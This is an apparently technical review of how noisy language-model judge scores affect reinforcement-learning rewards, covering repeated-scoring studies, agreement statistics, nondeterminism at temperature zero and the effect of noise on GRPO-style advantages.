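# Sampling variance of language-model judge scores used as rewards

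## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and what counts as noise

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes a response to a prompt, the response receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. A summary or a piece of medical advice has no answer key, so developers who train on such tasks often use a judge, which is a second language model prompted to grade the response.

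Language models choose each word at random from a weighted list, so a judge given the same response and the same instructions may return a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. Training uses whichever score the judge returns. Averaging the scores from several calls can reduce this variation, but it doesn't fix the other faults in judge rewards, such as a tendency to overrate long answers.

Using a judge's scores as rewards grew out of work on AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model compare pairs of responses against written principles, then trained a preference model on those comparisons and used its output as the reward. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also tried skipping the preference model and having a language model rate each response directly during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025)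 gave the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt.

### What the judge returns

The simplest verdict is accept or reject, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A rating is more detailed. In the direct method of Lee and colleagues, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 74% of comparisons.

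A rubric total combines many small verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, and in one version of their method the judge decided separately whether the response met each item. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

The weights are 1.0 for an "essential" criterion, 0.7 for an "important" one and 0.3 for an "optional" one. In a rubric with one essential, two important and one optional criterion, the weights sum to 2.7. A response that meets everything except one important criterion earns 2.0 ÷ 2.7, or 0.74. If the judge marks the essential criterion as unmet on the next call, the reward for the same text drops to 0.37.

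Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric at once and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. This version gave the best results overall, although it hides how the judge weighed the items. Separate verdicts remain common. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a usual configuration as one call per criterion, with a written critique followed by true or false. Rubrics are also used alongside answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats them as a complement to exact checks, because checking the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning that led to it.

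### From scores to advantages

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

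advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token (word or word fragment) in the response has that same advantage. Training makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original work sampled 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, and Zhang and colleagues sampled 8.

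Zhang and colleagues give an example in which six responses receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263.

| Responses | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.8 | +0.125 | +0.47 |
| One | 0.6 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
| One | 0 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

The response at 0.6 may be decent, but training makes it less likely because most of the other responses in its group scored higher. The six tied responses all get the same advantage, even if the judge missed differences in their quality. Had all eight scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Finer scales help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight settings they compared.

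The formula also removes the overall level of the scores, so adding 0.1 to every reward in the table doesn't change the advantages. A judge that is equally lenient towards every response to a prompt therefore has no effect on them. An error matters only when it differs between responses in the same group.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that dividing by the standard deviation can make updates unstable when a prompt is so easy or so hard that its rewards barely differ. The division also enlarges small differences that come only from judge noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), skips the division and uses the reward minus the group mean.

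### Deserved score, stable error and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus evaluation noise. A slightly broader version of their equation covers errors that follow no pattern:

score on one call = deserved score + stable error + sampling noise on that call.

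The deserved score is what the response would get if someone applied the task's standard correctly. Wang and colleagues stress that this score is usually unobservable for open-ended work.

A judge's expected score for a response is the average score it would give over infinitely many calls with the same prompt and settings. The stable error is the expected score minus the deserved one. If this error follows a pattern across responses, such as extra credit for length or self-praise, it is a bias. It may also be specific to one response, such as a misreading of one proof that the judge repeats on every call.

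Sampling noise is the remainder, the distance of a single score from the expected score. Over many calls it averages to zero by definition.

Suppose a judge scores one response ten times on a ten-point scale and returns 7, 8, 7, 6, 7, 7, 8, 6, 7 and 7. The mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, which is a fair estimate of the noise in any single score. If the response deserves a 5, the stable error is about +2. If it deserves a 9, the stable error is about −2. The ten scores are equally compatible with both cases, and collecting more would give a more precise estimate of the expected score without showing which score the response deserves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point with a thermometer whose readings agree perfectly with one another but are always two degrees too high.

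If an accept-or-reject judge accepts a certain wrong answer on 90% of calls, its expected score is 0.9. The deserved score is 0, so the stable error is 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. The noise would be largest, at 0.5, if the judge accepted the answer half the time, so a judge that went from accepting it on 50% of calls to 90% would become less noisy but be wrong more often.

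Measuring stable error requires a reference from outside the judge. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct labels, which works only to the extent that the three models don't make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known error themselves. They increased the reward by a fixed amount whenever a response showed a chosen feature, so they knew exactly how much the reward had changed.

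### Four sources of variation

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates randomness within one judge, systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and settings, and disagreement between judge models. For rewards, it helps to sort these sources of error by which change reveals them. Repeating the call reveals sampling noise. Rewording the judge's instructions or using another judge model reveals errors that repeated calls do not. None of these changes reveals errors that every available judge shares.

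Repeated calls differ because the judge samples its words at random. Most of this variation depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero the model takes the most likely word each time, although, as Yagubyan notes, batching and rounding on the provider's machines can still change the output. Lee and colleagues avoided sampling the final score by averaging the ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This gives the expected score in one call when the judge outputs a number directly. If the judge writes a critique first, the critique still varies between calls, and the probabilities vary with it.

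The effect of prompt wording is harder to spot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical judges that each pick candidate A half the time. The first picks A with probability one half under every prompt. The second always picks A under half of the possible prompts and always picks B under the rest. Only the first gives different answers when the same call is repeated, so a team that tested the second with a single prompt would find it perfectly consistent.

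Lowering the temperature can make a judge's verdicts less random but more dependent on the wording of the prompt. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from about 35% to under 1%, while their measure of dependence on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. To see how this can happen, suppose a judge picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. At temperature 0, it picks A on every call under the first wording and B on every call under the second, so the verdict depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of wording.

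Separating the effect of a judge prompt's wording from noise takes at least two calls per wording. A team that tries five judge prompts once each and gets five different scores can tell little about whether wording or noise caused the differences. In a control test, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen identical prompts under different labels, so wording could have no effect. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was still 0.041. After they corrected for disagreement between calls, the estimate was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

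The choice of judge model can shift scores much more. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged one another's answers to a conversation benchmark on a ten-point scale. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B. Much of that gap is leniency, which GRPO subtracts out as long as one judge scores the whole group. But the judges also ranked the models differently, and three different models came first depending on the judge. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that run continuously, one judge gave all seven models higher scores in the continuous mode. A judge from a different model family re-scored the same transcripts and gave all seven lower scores in that mode.

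Errors that all judges share are the hardest to detect, because they don't make the judges disagree. If every model on a panel gives extra credit for length, the average score will include that extra credit. Zhu and colleagues' model of scores has this limit because it measures each judge's offset from the panel's mean, which already includes any error the whole panel shares.

### What averaging can remove

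Averaging a judge's scores reduces only the noise from whatever varies between calls. Ten calls to one judge with one prompt differ only in the judge's random word choices, so averaging them reduces the sampling noise but not the effects of the prompt's wording or the judge model. Language models comparing two responses also tend to favour a position, so Lee and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Two runs in the same order would have taken as much compute without reducing the positional error.

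Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the part of a score that wrongly separates two responses has a shared error of 1.0 and typical errors of 0.8 from the choice of judge model, 0.5 from the wording and 0.7 from the single call. If these sources are independent, their squared errors add, and averaging divides each squared error by the number of separate draws from that source.

| Calls per response | Shared | Judge model | Wording | Single call | Total squared error |
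|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.38 |
| 16, one judge and one wording | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.92 |
| 16, four judges with four wordings each | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.21 |

With these invented numbers, sixteen identical calls remove nearly all the noise and cut the total squared error by about a fifth, while sixteen calls spread over different judges and wordings cut it by about half. These results depend on the proportions chosen, and for a judge whose main fault is noise, repetition alone would remove most of the error. The shared column stays at 1.00 in every row. To find that error, a team has to compare the panel's scores with something outside the panel, such as a set of responses graded by people, as the Stanford chapter recommends.

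## How often judges disagree with themselves: repeated-scoring studies

In seven studies from December 2024 to September 2026, researchers measured sampling noise by sending a judge the same input several times and comparing the outputs. The average share of calls that differed from the judge's most common verdict ranged from under 1% to more than 13%, depending on the judge, the task and the temperature. On the most contested items, the share reached about half.

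Most of the judges had to choose between responses. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, 2024) asked them to pick the best of five answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) and Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) had them choose between two. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) and Yagubyan collected both comparisons and ratings of single responses. Lau (*Same Input, Different Scores*, 2026) collected only numerical scores, and Zhu and Zhang (*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, 2026) had judges rank ten candidate solutions at once.

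| Study | Judges | Material | Calls per item | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, first test | Three models | Five answers to each reasoning question | 100 | 0.25 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen3-32B | News summaries, chatbot conversations | 3 | 0.6 |
| Lau | GPT-4o and its mini version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.5 | Answers from a company's chatbot | 10 | 0 and 1 |
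| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 29 pairs of good responses | 50 at temperature 1, 10 at temperature 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models | Pairs from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 and MiniMax models | Pairs from two benchmarks, LLMBar and PandaLM | Up to 5 | 0.7 |
| Zhu and Zhang | Four hosted models, one self-hosted | 100 requests to rank ten solutions | 5 or more | 0 |

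### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a question. At temperature 1 it averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Two calls disagree with each other more often than that. On a question with a flip rate of 14%, the chance that two calls give opposite verdicts is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. Some of the flips come from response order rather than sampling noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the two responses between calls and a judge that favours whichever comes first will change its verdict with the order.

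A judge can also match its earlier verdict by luck, which happens more often when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of responses, and two runs over the same responses agree on 88% of them. If the runs had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the responses and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

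kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

For a judge that accepts half of all responses, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 88% gives a kappa of 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of runs. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and on ordered scales it can count a near miss as less serious than a large one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement, and none of their three judges reached it on either of two tasks:

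| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Additional runs, up to ten in early tests, had no significant effect on alpha. This is expected because alpha describes the reliability of a single run.

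McDonald's omega, the measure that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recommend, describes the combined result of all the calls. If the calls are equally informative and their errors are independent, then for n calls with a single-call reliability of r,

omega = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

A judge with a single-call reliability of only 0.3 gets an omega of 0.98 over 100 calls. The 0.3 is the relevant figure for someone who plans to use one call per response as a reward. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also showed that a one-off check can mislead. They computed the agreement among three judges separately for each of 100 repeats, and it ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, although half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469.

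Norman and colleagues report a much larger gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, they report that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Both figures compare the judge with human labels, so they measure accuracy, not repeatability. Chance agreement explains only part of the gap. If the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because Norman and colleagues exclude items that people called a tie from the 85% figure but apparently include them in kappa. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%.

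The same judges agreed with themselves far more than with people. Over three to five runs at temperature 0, their alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one response is objectively correct.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

The most repeatable judge in that study, Qwen 3 8B, was also one of the least accurate. Its alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench was the highest of the 17 judges, but its kappa against the correct JudgeBench answers was only 0.29. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

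Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate across separate calls to the same judge. A correlation of 1 means every call gets the same items wrong, and 0 means the errors are independent. On LLMBar, a set of pairs built to mislead judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

Together with a judge's accuracy, these correlations give the probability that two calls disagree about whether A or B is better, which is 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − correlation). The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the right response in 46% of the pairs. At that accuracy, a correlation in the Qwen3 range means that two calls disagree on only 1% to 3% of pairs, so asking the judge again would correct few of its errors. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.7, would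 disagree with itself on about 10%.

### Noise in numerical scores

For numerical ratings, the natural measure is the standard deviation of repeated scores. Yagubyan had each judge rate every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points and made up 45% of the variance in single scores, while differences between questions made up the other 55%. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between items, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

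GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the score gap between the two responses to a question matters more than differences between questions. The average gap in expected score was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If each response is scored once, the difference between the two scores has noise of 0.60 × √2, or 0.85 points. If that noise follows a bell curve, single scores would put responses 0.36 points apart in the right order about 66% of the time, and responses 0.19 points apart about 59% of the time. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 and are therefore hard to rank. Such close matches may also be common late in training, when most of the policy's responses are good.

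Lau's judges scored answers between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. The average standard deviation was low, but some cases were extreme. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave most answers 1 for accuracy, but it gave a few answers 1 on some runs and 0 on others. An even split between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on this scale.

Lau also found that judges sometimes broke the required output format, which led the software to record wrong or invalid scores. If a training system counts unreadable replies as zero, these format errors would add noise to the reward.

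### Why scores vary at temperature zero

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise for many judges. The table gives the share of calls that differed from the judge's majority verdict. The first two rows come from Yagubyan and the others from Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | Material | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 close pairs | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29 close pairs | 13.9% | 7.9% |
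| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | – | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | JudgeBench | – | 6.1% |
| Average of 17 judges | MT-Bench | – | 3.1% |
| Average of 17 judges | JudgeBench | – | 5.0% |

The lower four rows slightly understate the noise because, with three to five calls per item, each call heavily influences the majority.

In Lau's tests, lowering the temperature to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini's scores and clearly reduced it for the GPT models, but barely changed it for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 1, though with ten runs per question this may be due to chance.

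Identical inputs often give different outputs even at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which Willison (2025) excerpts. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic may add the same numbers in a different order.

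The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, because 1004 rounds to 1000 after each addition. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that word may then change too. This can happen at many points when a judge writes a long critique before its score.

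Thinking Machines Lab found that varying load affects nearly all hosted models, whatever type of chip they run on. The lab rejected an older explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because language models in normal use rarely contain operations where that order matters.

Zhu and Zhang sent Qwen3.7-plus the same 100 requests ten times over two days. Each request asked it to rank ten solutions. Two rounds on the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of the requests, and two rounds on different days did so for 80.0%. The rankings therefore varied between calls, and waiting a day added almost no further variation. A second series over five days gave nearly the same result.

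In a comparison of four providers, the same-day figure ranged from 74% for a Mistral model to 88% for a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's service returns an identifier for the version it is running, and this identifier stayed the same throughout, so an unchanged version label does not guarantee unchanged scores. Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts in the project's two original campaigns, but that total is not the sample size. The next-day test in those campaigns, for example, used 100 pairs of identical requests.

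Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, using software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings matched, compared with 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Training runs usually send many judge calls at once, so the result from the busy server is probably the better guide to how consistent scores would be in training.

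At temperature 0, a judge's verdict can be perfectly repeatable even when the decision was close, a problem that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call "fixed randomness". Haldar and Hockenmaier report that judges were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate on summaries with sampling turned off, though this drop is no larger than the ordinary variation between their runs.

### Which responses and scales vary most

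Most of the noise comes from close comparisons. In Yagubyan's study at temperature 1, the median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. But for each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, and one question reached 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict.

The unstable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, while flip rates for knowledge and role-play questions were below 5%. With only two to four questions in each category, these differences were not statistically significant. The two judges were also inconsistent on different kinds of questions. On ethics questions, the flip rate was 0% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1-mini.

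Because the noise is so uneven, an average is a poor guide to how many calls a particular response needs. Yagubyan took the majority of 50 calls as the judge's settled verdict and checked how often fewer calls gave the same verdict. One call did so 86.6% of the time. On average, reaching 90% took three calls and reaching 95% took eleven. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The abstract wrongly implies that 15 calls were enough for 95% on these questions.) These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

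Judges' scores tend to be noisier on harder material. In the study by Norman and colleagues, 14 of the 17 judges were less consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

How consistently a judge repeats its scores also depends on the criterion. Lau found that completeness scores varied most. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low reliability on fluency. The low fluency result may be partly due to alpha's correction for chance. If nearly every summary gets a high fluency score, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha substantially.

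A judge can repeat its ratings consistently and still rate poorly. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar studied four judges on the same collection of summaries. For each rating, they computed a set of scores, out of the five possible, large enough to include the right one with a guaranteed probability. The sets averaged about 3.0 scores for relevance and 4.9 for both fluency and factual consistency, so a judge's rating of fluency or factual consistency ruled out almost none of the possible scores.

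The output format affects how much of the noise is visible. In an earlier test, Zhu and Zhang repeated their 100 requests the next day. Only 78 rankings matched exactly, but the top choice matched in 95, and 98.6% of the individual pairs kept their order. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and one reversed pair is enough to prevent an exact match. Half of the 22 mismatches were a single swap of two neighbours. A reward based only on the top choice would have changed much less often than one based on the full ranking.

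### From benchmark items to a policy's own responses

Most of these studies used fixed benchmark responses, often written by different models. The responses in a GRPO group all come from one policy and tend to be more alike. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation depend on how much the responses differ, so the published figures can overstate a judge's reliability in training.

Yagubyan's scores show how large the difference could be. The variance between questions was about 0.44 and the noise variance was 0.36, which gives a reliability of 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.36), or 0.55. If the expected scores of a policy's responses to one prompt had half the standard deviation of the scores across questions, their variance would be 0.11. With the same judge noise, the reliability would fall to 0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.36), or 0.23.

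Another of Zhu and Zhang's experiments is closer to training conditions. A model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A judge at temperature 0 then read all or part of each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was right. When the judge repeated a subset of these estimates, the median change was 0.007. But the estimates for the four solutions to a problem typically spanned only 0.011, so these small changes were enough to reorder the solutions. The rankings from the first and second rounds had a median correlation of 0.40.

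For 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their choice of problems and expect steadier rankings where responses differ more. But such groups also occur in training whenever a prompt is easy or hard for the policy. Suppose four correct solutions receive rewards of 0.950, 0.953, 0.957 and 0.961. Their rewards should be equal, which would make their advantages zero. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are about −1.27, −0.54, +0.42 and +1.39, as large as they would be if the solutions differed greatly in quality.

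The judges in these studies may also behave differently from those in a training run. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models to keep the comparison even, so their figures may not apply to judges that reason at length before scoring.

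## What the noise does to a policy update, in theory

When a training run calls the judge once per response, the scores in a group differ for two reasons. The judge would rate some responses higher on average, and each call adds noise of its own. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on training a model for legal, tax and news work, treat the noise as independent of the expected score, so the two variances add:

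variance of single scores = S² + N².

S is the standard deviation of the expected scores within the group, and N is the standard deviation of the noise. S ÷ N is the signal-to-noise ratio. Subtracting the group's mean shrinks both parts in the same proportion, so the share of the advantages' variance that is signal is

signal share = S² ÷ (S² + N²).

If the judge returned its expected score on every call, the advantages would be free of noise. The covariance between these noise-free advantages and the noisy ones is S², because the noise is unrelated to the expected scores and adds nothing on average. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

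correlation = S² ÷ (S × √(S² + N²)) = √(signal share).

Suppose the standard deviations of the signal and the noise, S and N, are both 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The signal share is 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5, and the correlation is 0.71. Averaging four calls per response divides the noise variance by four, to 0.0025. The signal share rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.0125, or 0.8, and the correlation to 0.89.

The noise can also give an advantage the wrong sign, so that training discourages a response it should encourage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out how often this happens when the noise follows a bell curve. For a response one standard deviation from the mean of a group of G responses, the probability of the correct sign is

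Φ((S ÷ N) ÷ √(1 − 1/G)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The last column of the table uses groups of eight.

| Calls averaged | Noise standard deviation | Signal share | Correlation | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 99.9% |

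A ratio of 1 may be optimistic. The signal share estimated from Yagubyan's scores was 0.23 for a policy whose responses are fairly similar. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 and a correct sign about 72% of the time.

All these figures take the judge's expected scores as the target, even where those scores are wrong.

### Why noise cancels and bias adds up

A policy-gradient update is a sum over responses of each response's advantage multiplied by the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely. Noise in a score pushes the policy towards the response if it raises the score and away if it lowers it. When the noise has zero mean, these errors cancel on average, so the plain policy gradient, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, remains unbiased.

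Independent noise partly cancels across responses, but bias accumulates because it has the same sign every time the policy shows the favoured feature. Suppose the judge scores responses with a confident opening 0.02 too high, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 such responses, the noise typically adds up to 0.10 × √100 = 1.0 in either direction, while the bias adds up to 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. Over 10,000 responses, the totals are about 10 for the noise and 200 for the bias.

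Stable errors without a pattern, such as a misread proof, fall between these cases. Misreadings of unrelated proofs push the policy in unrelated directions, so they can partly cancel over many prompts, much as noise does. They cancel less well when training repeats the same few prompts many times and the policy keeps writing the same misjudged response.

Even the noise doesn't cancel completely, because each update changes the policy that generates the next responses. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of random sampling to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a small population. The policy would drift even with a perfect judge, because a group of eight responses is only a small sample of what it could generate. Judge noise increases this drift, which is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the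 square root of the group size. A lower learning rate and larger groups therefore also reduce the damage from judge noise.

Group-relative advantages can also be biased for reasons unrelated to the judge. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, so the policy learns only from mixed groups, which are not typical. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 99% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer then scores 0.01 above the policy's average. But any group of eight that contributes to the update contains at least one wrong answer, so a right answer in it scores at least 0.125 above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

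### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, which includes the noise. When S and N are both 0.10, it divides by about 0.14 instead of the 0.10 it would use with a noise-free judge. The part of each advantage that reflects real differences shrinks to 71% of its noise-free size, and the rest of the advantage is noise.

The next table splits the typical size of an advantage into these two parts for several prompts, all with a noise standard deviation of 0.10. The figures apply to groups large enough for their standard deviation to be close to √(S² + N²). Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so both parts keep their original size.

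| Spread of expected scores (S) | GRPO, signal | GRPO, noise | Dr. GRPO, signal | Dr. GRPO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the responses are equally good, so GRPO's advantages are entirely noise but still full size. Reducing the judge's noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 would lower the noise in Dr. GRPO's advantages to 0.01, but the noise in GRPO's would stay at 1.00.

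*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender models whose rewards rest on answers from a limited number of people, shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives small reward differences the same total weight as large ones. If the standard deviation uses G − 1 in its denominator, where G is the number of responses in a group, the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards add up to exactly G − 1. In a group of eight where one response scores higher than seven tied ones, that response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the gap is 0.001 or 1. When the gap is about as large as the noise, chance determines which response gets the 2.47.

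The same study considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.25 and one group's scores differ only by noise of 0.02, the typical advantage in that group is 0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, derives a minimum for the random error in a prompt's gradient under GRPO. All else equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it. The prompts that provide the least training signal can therefore produce the noisiest updates.

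Dropping groups with tied rewards does little to solve this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO with DAPO, which drops groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. This rule removes every group of all-correct responses when the checker is exact, but most of those groups remain when the judge is noisy. If the policy answers a prompt correctly every time and the judge accepts correct answers on 70% of calls, about 94% of groups of eight will contain both verdicts and be kept.

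There are still reasons to keep the division. Chen and colleagues trained on several collections of tasks with different reward scales, and without the division, the collections with the most variable rewards would have dominated the updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with finely graded, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. A judge that rates mostly good responses from 1 to 10 gives rewards that are noisy and close together.

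### Accept-or-reject judges and Youden's J

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the strength of the signal depends on how much more often it accepts right responses than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts right responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then

expected reward = b + (a − b) × (1 if the response is right, 0 if it is wrong).

The standalone term b is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by a − b, which is Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0.

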